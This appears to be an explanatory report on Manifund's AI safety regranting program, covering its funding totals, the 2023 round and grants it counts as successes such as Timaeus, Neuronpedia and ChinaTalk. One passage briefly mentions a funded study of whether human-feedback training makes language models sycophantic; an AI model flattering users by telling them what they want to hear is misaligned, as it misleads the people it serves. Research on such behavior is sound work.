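# Manifund's AI Safety Regranting Program: What Its Public Reviews Show About Decentralized Grantmaking

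## How Manifund's regranting works and how much it has given

In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a chosen individual, called a regrantor, who decides which projects to fund. Regrantors usually work in the field they fund and do this part-time, and each award they make is called a regrant. Manifund, a small American nonprofit that Austin Chen co-founded in 2023, has run a regranting program every year since. Most of the money goes to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Nearly all the evidence about the program comes from public reviews by Chen, his staff and some of the regrantors. They know the grants well, but they also have to raise money for the next round.

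In 2023 a researcher who wanted a few months' salary for an AI safety project had few places to apply. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, wound down as its leaders resigned, as Decrypt reported in *FTX Foundation Shutters Effective Altruism Fund as Key Execs Resign*. The largest remaining funder was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Small applications mostly went to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), where a committee of part-time managers voted on them. The two funders were not very independent of each other. Open Philanthropy had funded the LTFF's parent organization, EA Funds, and had hired the LTFF's chair. In 2023 EA Funds announced that it wanted more distance from Open Philanthropy.

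The other problem was delay. Lightspeed Grants, a funder that opened that summer, estimated that each application could leave applicants uncertain for weeks to months, and said donors made this worse by waiting to see whether someone else would pay first. Manifund proposed to let more people make funding decisions. Its application to Open Philanthropy, which the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) published on his blog, described regrantors as people with small discretionary budgets who would find projects in their personal and professional networks.

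### One grant, step by step

In February 2026 Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, gave $200,000 to Forethought, a research group working on how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Manifund's public dashboard of every regrant, *Where regrantors give*, lists the grant with Nanda's explanation that he asked Forethought to apply.

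A regrant can also start with the applicant. Anyone can post a proposal to Manifund's open call, a public page, for regrantors and other donors to look over. The researcher Jesse Hoogland found his first backers there in the summer of 2023, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023).

Each project gets a public page, and the regrantor commits a sum and explains why in writing. Nanda wrote that he values Forethought's high-level strategic thinking about what people should be doing. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, added $100,000 and credited the group with raising research areas that he and some of his collaborators had not considered. Three more regrantors contributed a combined $65,000. Each of the five could act without the others' consent, though they could all read each other's reasons.

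Manifund's staff then check the grant. Under the program's rules, Manifund can pay charities and individuals, and sometimes companies after due diligence, but as a US charity it cannot fund political campaigns. It can veto any grant for any reason, but promises to defer strongly to the regrantor's judgement. Regrantors may support projects they are involved in, but these grants get extra scrutiny. Manifund later added a rule that regrantors generally may not pay their own salaries.

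The last step is payment. Many small recipients have no charity of their own, so a donor who wants a tax deduction cannot easily pay them. Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor, receiving the donation as a registered charity and passing the money on. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* lists the tasks its staff take over, including the signed grant agreement and the bank transfer. According to Manifund (2025), urgent funding can reach the recipient's account less than a week after the regrantor recommends the grant.

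The Forethought grant shows the procedure well, but it was about thirteen times the program's average size. In its 2025 advice to regrantors, Manifund described good regrants as often "local, small & fast" and suggested that larger funders should already be aware of an organization that had raised $1 million.

### The Future Fund's trial

The idea came from the FTX Future Fund, whose collapse had left the gap. FTX Future Fund (2022) describes its regranting trial through mid-June of that year. The fund started with 20 regrantors in late February and had signed up more than 100 by early April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It set aside over $100 million for the six-month test. Staff screened regrantors' recommendations for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved them within 72 hours. In one case, a regrantor read a law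 student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund the student to work on biosecurity policy. Staff approved the grant in less than a day, in time for the student to turn down a law firm.

By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budget and received a new one. The staff were pleased overall. Regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar granted as the fund's open call, which had drawn over 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them.

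Most of the regrants went to opportunities that the fund's staff thought they would not otherwise have known about. But the staff would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by dollar value, without deferring much to the regrantor. This suggests regrantors were useful mainly for finding opportunities, and only sometimes for backing grants the staff would have rejected.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it is a share of dollars rather than of grants. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. The 110 grants under $50,000 totaled about $2 million, so the staff could have doubted all of them and still reported 80%. Most of Manifund's grants are that small, and the trial doesn't show how often regrantors and professional staff would disagree about them.

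The staff promised a more systematic review after October 2022, but it seems never to have appeared, since FTX failed in November 2022. The only remaining review is an early report by the people running the trial, written before most of the funded projects had produced anything.

One of the larger regrants was a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. Chen worked there before Manifund, and the company was already experimenting with charitable funding. Manifund's legal name is still Manifold for Charity.

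### What Manifund changed, and who picked the regrantors

Manifund launched its version in July 2023 with about $2 million, roughly a fiftieth of what the Future Fund had set aside. It published every grant with the names of the regrantor and recipient, the amount and the reasons, and told people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. It did not pay its regrantors. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants, with extra pay if the fund later backed a project they had seeded. Chen suspected that this had created bad incentives, and preferred to launch first and decide on pay later.

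The program launched with 14 regrantors. An anonymous donor known as "D" supplied $1.5 million of the money and nominated the regrantors with the largest budgets, $400,000 each. Manifund's team chose those with $50,000 budgets. The program therefore spread decisions about projects among more people, but one donor and a very small staff still chose those people.

Two of the small budgets went to Chen and to Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's first engineer and Chen's wife. They said they could not build a good tool for regrantors without using it. An anonymous critic called the arrangement close to corrupt. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker, but argued that the money would otherwise have sat in a bank account. Manifund had told its main donor in advance.

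Outsiders could also apply for budgets. A week after the launch, Chen reported in *What we're funding (week 1)* (Austin, 2023) that 15 people had applied and that he had taken on two and shortlisted four. By 2025 the staff had written down that they wanted regrantors with good taste in people and projects, at least five hours a month for the work, and knowledge of a place or subject that other funders covered badly. They mostly avoided professional grantmakers, reasoning that these people could already direct money to projects they liked, so a Manifund budget would change less.

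### How much money has moved

In early July 2026, the dashboard showed $5.1 million in 331 grants from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. The average grant was about $15,400, compared with roughly $185,000 in the Future Fund's trial. The average per project was higher, about $25,400, because several regrantors often support the same project and Manifund counts each contribution as a separate grant, including five for Forethought.

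Manifund's *YC W24 Application* (2023), written for the startup accelerator Y Combinator, gives about $1.9 million for the regrantors in the 2023 round. The $2 million that Manifund reported in its review of that year covers all its programs. For the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, the dashboard lists 146 grants and $2.0 million spent out of a budget of $2.1 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) puts the total regranting budget to date at $5.2 million, which leaves about $1.2 million for 2024.

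The money was distributed less evenly than the averages suggest. About half of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle were for $5,000 or less, while the five grants to Forethought accounted for 18% of the money. Some budgets may still have gone unused, though on a smaller scale than before. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 made none of the grants on the list, although the program as a whole spent nearly everything it had.

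By 28 November 2026, Manifund had moved $5.64 million through regrantors, about half a million more than the total in July. All its programs together had given $18 million to 520 projects, so figures for Manifund as a whole overstate regranting by a factor of about three.

For the 2026 round, Manifund's staff asked donors for at least $2 million and hoped for $5 million, plus 5% for Manifund's own costs. They then published *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), a list of people who might receive $50,000 each "if we raise $2m". They also offered to handle the paperwork for anyone who wanted to regrant $50,000 or more of their own money. Manifund does not appear to have announced how much the appeal raised. The growth since July shows that regranting continued, but not whether the new round reached its minimum.

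### The other funders at the end of 2026

The 2023 funding gap has largely closed, at least in dollars. The figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Many are estimates, some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and Manifund's row covers all its programs.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Who decides | Time to a decision |
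|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Professional staff | Within 3 months for its open programs |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Funders, advised by part-time recommenders | About 5 months in the 2026 main round |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45M | Funders, advised by paid evaluators | About 2 months planned for the first round |
| BlueDot Impact | Almost none | $11M | Its own staff | 5 days on average for grants up to $20,000 |
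| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Individual regrantors and donors | Days |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | $1.2M | $4M | One full-time head, with advisers | 6–8 weeks |

Manifund is still faster than the big funders, but it is no longer the only fast funder. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026, had made 1,181 small "rapid grants" by November, more than three times the number of grants Manifund's regrantors had made in three years.

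Other funders also let one person approve a grant. The SFF, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has long financed, gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick "speculation grants" between its main rounds. This is also regranting, and the budgets total about $20 million, about three and a half times what Manifund's regrantors have given in total. At Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, some invited grantors can make immediate grants on their own authority. Lightcone Commons also imports proposals from Manifund, splits the cost of a project among the funders who want it, and pays evaluators 2% of the money that funders allocate on their advice.

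The LTFF has closed. Its managers announced the decision in August 2026 in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. They said that they had other work they thought more valuable, that other funders now made many small grants, and that some of the grants they liked best, such as those to individuals and companies, created legal problems for the parent charity. They planned to give about $2.8 million of the remaining $3.7 million or so to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and to use the other $0.9 million as seed money for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

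EA Funds announced that fund at the same time. It takes applications at any time, mostly for early-stage projects, and its grants are typically below $150,000. The LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. It had relied on managers who spent most of their working time on other work, much as Manifund relies on its regrantors. The LTFF's successor relies on full-time staff instead. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) warned donors that an earlier evaluation of the LTFF could not carry over to a fund with a new team and a different scope. As of 1 November, the new fund had not published any grants.

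## The 2023 round: what was funded, how fast and how well

In *Manifund 2023 in Review*, Chen and Weinberg of Manifund report that the organization sent $2.06 million to 88 projects that year across all its programs. About three quarters of the money, $1.57 million, went to 27 projects in technical AI safety, which is research on AI systems themselves. Ten projects in AI governance, which covers laws, policy and company rules, received $112,000. Some projects count in more than one category. Impact certificates, which let investors buy shares in a charitable project and collect if it later wins a prize, made up 34 of the 88 projects but only $45,000 of the money.

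The other 54 projects received grants worth about $2.01 million. Donors from outside the program gave $95,000 of this, and nearly all the rest came from regrantors. Three recipients got about 45% of everything Manifund sent out in 2023. Ethan Perez's research projects received $400,000, and MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers under mentors, received $190,000. Manifund puts the regrants to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, at $335,000.

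### Large and small budgets

Donor D nominated five well-known experts. Manifund chose eleven others and funded their budgets mostly from a general grant from SFF.

| | Large budgets | Small budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 5 | 11 |
| Budget each | Up to about $400,000 | About $50,000 |
| Total pool | $1.4M | $400,000 |
| Grants initiated | 5 | 11 |
| Grants supported | 15 | 41 |
| Manifund's score for itself | 7/10 | 8/10 |

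Both groups initiated an average of one grant per regrantor, but the experts had far more money. They started one project for every $280,000 in their pool, while the small regrantors started one for every $36,000. The experts also differed widely from one another. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made nine grants, and Manifund raised his budget to encourage him.

Manifund wished the other four had been more active. They made fewer grants than the small regrantors and discussed them less with colleagues. Manifund thought this was because D had picked people with great judgement who were already in high demand, and because $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time.

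Manifund used the small budgets to try what it called "hits-based delegating", after hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures because a few large successes should make up for them. It gave the budgets to a wide variety of people, many with little or no record of making grants. It expected some of them to do nothing, and some did stay inactive or withdraw.

Others went looking for projects. Joel Becker and Renan Araujo asked a source they trusted to recommend nine people who were from China or had lived there, and invited them to apply for scholarships of $2,400 to $4,800 for AI safety research. Gavriel Kleinwaks, who works on biosecurity, gave $41,700 of her $50,000 to a team that had to get a proposal to the British government by October. Becker had recommended the team to her but couldn't contribute himself because of a conflict of interest.

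The extra point for the small group is hard to interpret because Manifund gave no criteria for its scores and had picked the small regrantors itself. It had also hoped that their good grants would attract donors to their budgets, but this mostly didn't happen.

Two weeks before the end of the year, it looked as if much of the experts' money would go unspent. Then Hubinger, Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, spent their remaining budgets. The regrantors offered more than Manifund had budgeted for, so it rejected two grants it would otherwise have approved. It apologized to both applicants, who may have thought the money was coming.

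The deadline probably made this worse. Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all turned up in the last days of December. It thought regrantors could have found somewhat better projects earlier in the year, or funded these sooner, and it wanted to structure future budgets so that regrantors had no reason to wait. When the program launched in July, Chen had already said that regrantors had held their budgets for a few weeks and were spending more slowly than he had expected.

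### How fast the money moved

The clearest example of a fast grant is the $200,000 that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, gave to four research projects Perez was supervising. The projects had 11 full-time collaborators, eight of them from MATS, and were running short of money for computing, including paid access to commercial AI models. Aschenbrenner wrote on the grant's public page, Manifund's *4 different projects*, that Perez had contacted him "a couple days ago".

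On 24 October he gave another $200,000. Perez had reported that the first grant helped finish two papers, which his collaborators had submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. One investigated whether training on human feedback makes language models sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear. Three more projects were under way, and Perez had about six weeks of funding left.

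Aschenbrenner could decide this quickly because he already respected Perez and put a lot of weight on Perez's own enthusiasm for the projects. The two grants used up his whole budget for the year. They solved an urgent problem for a researcher he knew, but they didn't involve searching for unknown people or projects. It's unclear how soon Perez got the money, because Perez's Manifund account page dates both payments and the matching withdrawals only as roughly three years ago.

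Most of the figures Manifund has published about its speed are targets. At the 2023 launch, it expected the process to take less than two weeks once a regrantor and a recipient had talked. Manifund (2025) gives a figure of under a week, but only "when needed". Neither figure is an average, and outsiders can't calculate one from the public dashboard because it shows the month of each grant but not when the applicant first asked.

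At the time of the 2023 review, recipients had withdrawn $1.62 million, about $440,000 less than Manifund counted as sent. The December rush may explain much of that gap.

The LTFF published better measurements of its response times. In 2023 its outgoing chair reported that applicants between January 2022 and April 2023 had waited a median of 29 days for a response. She put the mean over the fund's whole history at 54 days, but called that figure very unstable. A small number of applicants had waited a very long time. She blamed a part-time staff that hadn't kept up with the growth in applications. EA Funds also reported a median of 20 days across all its funds for one 90-day period.

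For the larger funders there are mainly stated ranges and targets:

- **SFF:** Its main rounds take about six to eight months from announcement to recommendations, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund itself once waited about five months for a decision on a $90,000 grant. SFF's quick "speculation grants" can in principle come through in a week, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* sets no fixed timeframe.
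- **Coefficient Giving:** In its program for building up the AI safety field, the usual three months covers most decisions but not all, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*. For a call on AI and forecasting that closed in February 2026, Coefficient Giving aimed to respond in six to eight weeks.

Manifund's "under a week" and the LTFF's 29 days cover different periods. Manifund's figure runs from the regrantor's recommendation to the payment, so it excludes the time an applicant waits for a regrantor to take an interest, which might be a month. The LTFF's figure runs from the application to the answer, before any payment.

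Manifund also had competition for urgent requests in the summer of 2023. Lightspeed Grants planned to answer within 60 days and had evaluators who could fund urgent applications immediately.

Still, Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, quotes Jesse Hoogland as saying that this round's money let his group, Timaeus, start months earlier. Manifund was probably faster than the LTFF for people whom a regrantor already knew. There seems to be no published figure on its speed for people whom no regrantor knew.

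### What the judgement of quality rested on

Manifund was "reasonably happy" with the large regrantors' grants and thought the quality of the projects it supported was generally high. It based this partly on the opinion of D, who at a September review found the grants somewhat better than expected and was open to renewing the program. But much of the large regrantors' money was still unspent in December, so that opinion can't have covered the grants made in the final rush.

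The rest was the staff's own assessment, and they acknowledged its limits. Manifund lets regrantors decide because they know more about their fields than Manifund does, but this also makes their decisions very hard for Manifund to check.

Manifund said that almost every grant met at least one of three conditions: someone with special knowledge of the team or the work had evaluated it, the money or its speed had made a difference, or it was an obviously good grant of the kind the LTFF would make. Only the second condition concerns the grant's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. A grant that the LTFF would also have made may have had very little counterfactual effect. The staff asked readers whether their assessment seemed accurate, but on the Effective Altruism Forum the only comment on the post was an automatically generated summary.

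Special knowledge usually came from a personal connection. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, and Gleave had mentored the researcher behind a $10,500 literature review and was still working with him. A mentor knows things about a researcher that an application form wouldn't reveal, but is also likely to think well of a former student. An outsider reading the public explanation can't easily tell how much the knowledge and the goodwill each contributed to the decision.

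The MATS grant raised a similar question about employers. Tristan Hume, who worked at Anthropic, gave $150,000 of the $190,000. He said that people he met at MATS had impressed him, and that one participant's research had informed the strategy of a team at Anthropic. Hubinger contributed too. Weinberg, who was a fan of MATS, remarked that both men seemed willing to pay for the talent it brought "to their company and field". Anthropic stood to benefit from the grant, though that doesn't make it a bad one. Manifund later became less enthusiastic for another reason. It wrote in 2025 that it found Hubinger's grant to MATS less exciting than his grants to the people he mentored there, who had less money and were less well known.

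### Budgets for Manifund's own staff

The dispute over Chen's and Weinberg's $50,000 budgets was about whether building the website justified giving away that much money. One commenter on the launch announcement accepted that they should test their own product, but thought $10,000 would work just as well, with each grant a fifth of the size. The commenter also argued that making good software was not a reason to let someone hand out $50,000. Chen replied that $10,000 pays for a month or two of someone's salary, which is a single grant, and that staff make the grants at every similar funder. Weinberg listed improvements to the site that had come from using it, such as better questions for regrantors to answer when they explain a grant.

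Another commenter was not fully satisfied with Chen's answer, but thought that only the donor really had standing to object. That seems too narrow, because applicants also have an interest in who controls the money, and most of the small budgets didn't come from D.

Chen invited critics to judge the grants themselves. He spent half of his budget on proposals from the open call, including $2,500 for Neuronpedia, which Manifund now counts among its successes. He and another regrantor also invested $40,000 in Lantern Bioworks, a company working on bacteria meant to prevent tooth decay. Manifund disclosed that its staff had since tried the product. Separately from regranting, Manifund lent $300,000 to a trading firm belonging to Marcus Abramovitch, one of its regrantors, and earned a return. Manifund was open about all of this, but the review does not assess the staff's grants separately, and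 no outsider seems to have done so.

### Joel Becker's eight grants

Becker was one of four people who got a small budget by applying after the launch. He later published an account of his eight grants, which totaled about $51,000. The largest was $17,550 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology.

He had expected his unusually large professional network to be his main advantage, but it hardly mattered. Only one grant came from asking his contacts for recommendations, and only one other, to the AI consciousness researcher Robert Long, drew on private knowledge he would have had anyway. He wasn't sure why, but he suspected that good leads come from talking to people in person, which he had done less than usual that year, and that his contacts weren't in the habit of looking out for projects. His budget was also too small to launch an organization, so people had little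 reason to tell him about someone who ought to start one.

Becker still stood by most of his decisions. He was the first donor to nearly all of these projects, and most of them later received significant funding from others. Some of that later funding may not have reflected independent judgment, since other regrantors had sometimes deferred to his reasoning. It seems more telling that, by his account, three of the eight recipients asked for funding only because of him.

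Chen guessed that the work had taken 64 hours. Becker estimated that the process needed 59, with a range of 42 to 85, but he spent longer because he enjoyed it and wanted the practice. Over five months, 59 hours is about 12 a month, or one unpaid hour for every $860 he gave away. That helps explain why busier people with full-time jobs made few small grants.

### What applicants met

The open call drew 150 proposals in 2023. About 40 individual donors, many with no previous connection to Manifund, gave a total of $95,000. The largest gift was $25,000 for the independent researcher Joseph Bloom. Manifund scored the open call 6 out of 10. The call brought in projects that the staff would otherwise have missed, but screening proposals was constant work, and many didn't seem impactful or didn't suit Manifund.

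Applicants also had to compete with the regrantors' own ideas, because regrantors generally preferred to fund projects they had initiated. But regrantors initiated only 16 of the 54 grants, which would leave up to 38 for people who applied, or about one proposal in four. The real share was probably lower, as Becker guessed that regrantors had first come across most of the funded projects somewhere other than Manifund's site. Location may also have mattered, since most of the first regrantors were American, many from the San Francisco Bay Area. Weinberg said she was disappointed to have so few from Britain.

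Applicants who got a regrantor's attention could discuss their proposal in public with the person deciding on it. Brian Wang, who was seeking money for antiviral research, called this "a breath of fresh air" after talking with Becker. As far as the staff could tell, grantmakers and recipients usually had little contact after the payment, and Manifund offered no further support. Exceptions included Bloom's monthly updates to Abramovitch and the report from Perez that led to his second $200,000. Manifund considered nudging regrantors to check in every month. This would also have helped the staff, who at the end of 2023 knew a good deal about why regrantors had chosen these projects but much less about how the projects were going.

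## The grants Manifund counts as its successes

By the summer of 2026, Manifund's oldest regrants were three years old, and some of the projects had become sizeable organizations. Manifund (2026) listed its best grants in the post asking donors to fund that year's round. The first was Timaeus, the research group Jesse Hoogland started with money from four regrantors.

### Timaeus

In the summer of 2023, Hoogland and three colleagues used the open call to propose six months of research into whether "developmental interpretability" was worth pursuing. Researchers who take this approach try to understand AI models by studying how their internal structure forms during training, and in particular whether it forms in abrupt steps called phase transitions. According to the proposal, the team had no other funding yet but had sent broader requests to Lightspeed Grants and SFF.

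Four regrantors gave $143,200. Evan Hubinger gave the most, and the others were Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS. Richardson called this "the sweet spot for regranting", because donors could easily learn that Hubinger was an expert but had no other way to use what he knew privately about Hoogland.

SFF gave Timaeus about $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient Giving gave it $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new nonprofit it formed with researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Resolution then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, an amount both sides have confirmed. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as the funder's largest ever for AI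 safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs.

Timaeus also reported results from the 2023 research in *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, its 2024 request for more money. The group and its collaborators had found a way to measure how much a model's internal settings must change before its behavior does, and had applied it to models with hundreds of millions of parameters. They found phase transitions in very small models, while larger ones developed in stages without the same sharp jumps. Richardson thought this settled that the approach was worthwhile, though he didn't consider himself well placed to judge its chances of success.

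Adam Gleave, who contributed to Timaeus in 2024, praised how well the team worked but had not evaluated its research in depth. He was somewhat skeptical of this kind of theory and disclosed that he informally advised the group. Timaeus asked for $670,000 in that request and raised $80,680. That response doesn't suggest that Manifund's regrantors and donors thought they had found the best AI safety investment of 2023, although the program also had much less money in 2024.

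### The 53x calculation

In a separate post, Manifund (2026) treated Timaeus as a startup and the regrantors as its early investors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023.
2. It deserves credit for 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million.
3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700, so each dollar given in 2023 has grown 53-fold.
4. The regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole $5.2 million regranting budget to date.

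The main problem with counting Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution as a success is that whether it does any good depends on research that mostly hasn't happened yet. People buy shares in a startup because they expect it to earn money, whereas this grant is money for Resolution to spend. Resolution describes its plan as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". The grant is still evidence that a well-staffed funder thinks highly of the people involved, but Resolution has no other funder so far.

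That funder also had far more to give than before. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. A group of the same quality could therefore hope to raise several times more in 2026 than a few years earlier, so the regrantors can't take credit for all of the 53-fold growth.

The 20% is a guess, as Manifund more or less acknowledges. It thought that roughly half of the founding team came from Timaeus, but cut the share to 20% in case Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, deserved much of the credit. The founding team's makeup supports a larger share, since four of the seven people Resolution lists came from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet, its head of research. Resolution also gives the two groups' earlier work together as a main reason for joining forces. But Coefficient Giving's announcement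 describes a new organization led by Irving and doesn't mention Timaeus. The right share depends on how much Irving's team would have received without Timaeus, which only Coefficient Giving could estimate.

Manifund also left out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller fraction of it. Manifund assumed that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its imaginary equity every year, but it didn't reduce the regrantors' stake for the sales in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If Timaeus sold 20% in each of those years, the regrantors would keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original share.

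The table shows how much these choices matter. Only the first row is Manifund's result. The others are new calculations from the same figures.

| Assumptions | Value of the $143,000 stake |
|---|---|
| Manifund's own: 20% of $160M, no dilution | $7.6M |
| 20% of the $108M base only, no dilution | $5.15M |
| 20% of $160M, with 20% sold in each later year | $3.9M |
| 20% of the base only, with 20% sold in each later year | $2.6M |
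| 50% of $160M, with 20% sold in each later year | $9.8M |

Without dilution, the stake falls below $5.2 million if Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit. With Manifund's figure of 20% of the credit, it falls below that amount if more than about 12% of the equity was sold in each later year. So the claim that this one grant paid back the whole program could be right under its own assumptions, but it depends on numbers nobody knows.

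### What an earlier start was worth

Hoogland's more modest claim, that the regrants let his group start months sooner, is easier to believe. He also said other funders could see who was backing the work and why, and he was "pretty sure" this played a significant role in getting money from SFF and others. Manifund likewise thought Hubinger's and Kidd's public comments had probably helped the group get SFF funding.

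Richardson, though, thought Timaeus would probably have got the later funding anyway. Timaeus had requested money from SFF before the regrantors committed theirs. If he is right, the regrants gave Timaeus several months and some financial security, and little of the $160 million can be credited to them.

The value of those months is hard to estimate. Manifund cites *AI 2040*, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates its research, to argue that starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable. This follows only if the project is still three months further along when it matters. A group that starts in August instead of November may keep its head start for years or lose it to the next hiring delay.

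The regrantors may not have moved as fast as they could have, either. Austin Chen remembered a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo Research. Everyone thought the groups were obviously good, but nobody was sure whose budget the money should come from. Manifund criticizes large funders for the same behavior.

### Robert Long

Joel Becker's $7,200 grant to the AI consciousness researcher Robert Long is the smallest of these grants where the regrantor clearly knew something others didn't. Becker had been Long's housemate for a couple of months in early 2023. He heard Long describe experiments that needed access to the most advanced AI models, then decide not to ask the AI companies for it because Long was busy and the request might annoy people. Becker found this "preposterous" for one of the world's top experts on the subject.

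According to Long's project page, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long was spending about 20 hours a week on media requests and job applications. Becker offered to pay for five weeks of those hours, rounded up to 120 hours at $60 each, so that Long could do research instead. Other donors added about $4,800. Becker had doubts because he thought Long didn't need the money "in some sense", and because he was out of his depth on the science and relied on Long's judgement.

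Long later wrote on his Manifund page that the grant was "absolutely clutch". It helped him finish a paper with Ethan Perez on whether an AI system's statements about itself could be evidence of its moral status, and that paper led to further research. A year after the grant, he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Manifund credits Eleos with the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a leading AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

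Long was already writing the paper with Perez when Becker made the grant, so the grant paid for extra hours on existing work. Manifund lists Eleos AI next to the grant, but in his update Long credits the grant only with the research. Still, $7,200 was cheap for 120 hours of an expert's time, and Becker had been encouraging Long to do this kind of work since earlier that year.

### Joseph Bloom and Neuronpedia

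Abramovitch gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been doing independent research for six months, and an outside donor, Dylan Mavrides, gave another $25,000. Much of the evidence in Bloom's favor was public, including his work as one of two maintainers of TransformerLens, a popular software package for studying the insides of language models. But Google DeepMind had recently interviewed and rejected him, and some researchers thought he would learn more with a mentor than on his own.

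The project they funded didn't achieve much. Bloom studied small models that act in simple simulated worlds, hoping to learn how the models represent goals. After about four months, he wrote that he couldn't claim to have "moved the needle on alignment or mechanistic interpretability much with this work". Abramovitch and Mavrides agreed to his request to switch to sparse autoencoders, a new technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

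The successes came from the new project. Bloom wrote software for training sparse autoencoders, and Manifund says he used the grant to release it as SAE Lens. He also worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, and he now leads model transparency work at AISI. The regrant deserves credit for funding him while he changed projects, which a funder with fixed milestones might not have allowed. But half the $50,000 came from Mavrides, Neel Nanda supervised the new work through MATS, and Lightspeed Grants paid for another six months.

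Neuronpedia had a similar change of plan. In 2023 it was an online game in which players tried to explain what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Chen gave its creator, former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, $2,500 for work already done. Chen thought comparable software would cost $10,000 to $20,000 to build. He was confident in his judgement of web apps but had only a weak sense of whether this one would help AI safety. A donor, Anton Makiievskyi, enjoyed the game but couldn't see how naming neurons would be useful.

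Makiievskyi had a point, since Lin later dropped the game and turned Neuronpedia into a reference site for researchers. Lin worked with Bloom to put about 295,000 features from Bloom's autoencoders online, and researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic now use Neuronpedia's tools. Chen calls the grant one of his most prescient, which is fair if he funded Lin for his ability to build good software rather than for the game.

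The $2,500 is less likely to have made much difference. Lin thanks Manifund's staff for being his first donors, but he received $25,000 from another funder at about the same time. According to Neuronpedia's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, all the early grants had run out by February 2024 and Lin was paying the bills himself. The LTFF then funded him. A retroactive grant can encourage someone to continue, but Chen's gave Lin very little money to continue on.

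### ChinaTalk

ChinaTalk received about $37,600 between September 2023 and August 2024, nearly all of it from Becker and Hubinger. Jordan Schneider was running it part-time on $35,000 a year and supporting himself mainly by consulting. He had asked for $150,000, including $85,000 for a full-time researcher on China and AI safety. The regrants were too small to fund that position, so they mostly let him consult less.

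Becker explained his decision on the page for ChinaTalk's project, *Support for deep coverage of China and AI*. He had listened to the podcast for years and was suspicious that something this good had no funding. On a call, Schneider told him that Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, was very enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider grants this small. Schneider hadn't mentioned this in his application. Becker took the omission as a sign that Schneider was bad at writing Manifund proposals and wasn't trying to manipulate him. He then checked with a China expert and a senior researcher, and both were excited about the grant.

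The ChinaTalk grant is probably the best example of what regranting can add. The largest funder knew about ChinaTalk and liked it, but its staff couldn't spend time on a grant of this size. Becker could, and he thought others were avoiding China for political reasons that didn't apply to him. Schneider later wrote that Manifund was prompt, while other funders had paid him nine months later than promised.

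ChinaTalk's newsletter grew from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000 by the spring of 2025, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media noticed it in January 2025. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and funding from Coefficient Giving and others. But Schneider had reported 140% audience growth in the year before the grant, so it was already growing quickly. Becker had become "more bearish" by the time he gave another $5,000, though he still broadly supported the grant.

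### Apollo Research

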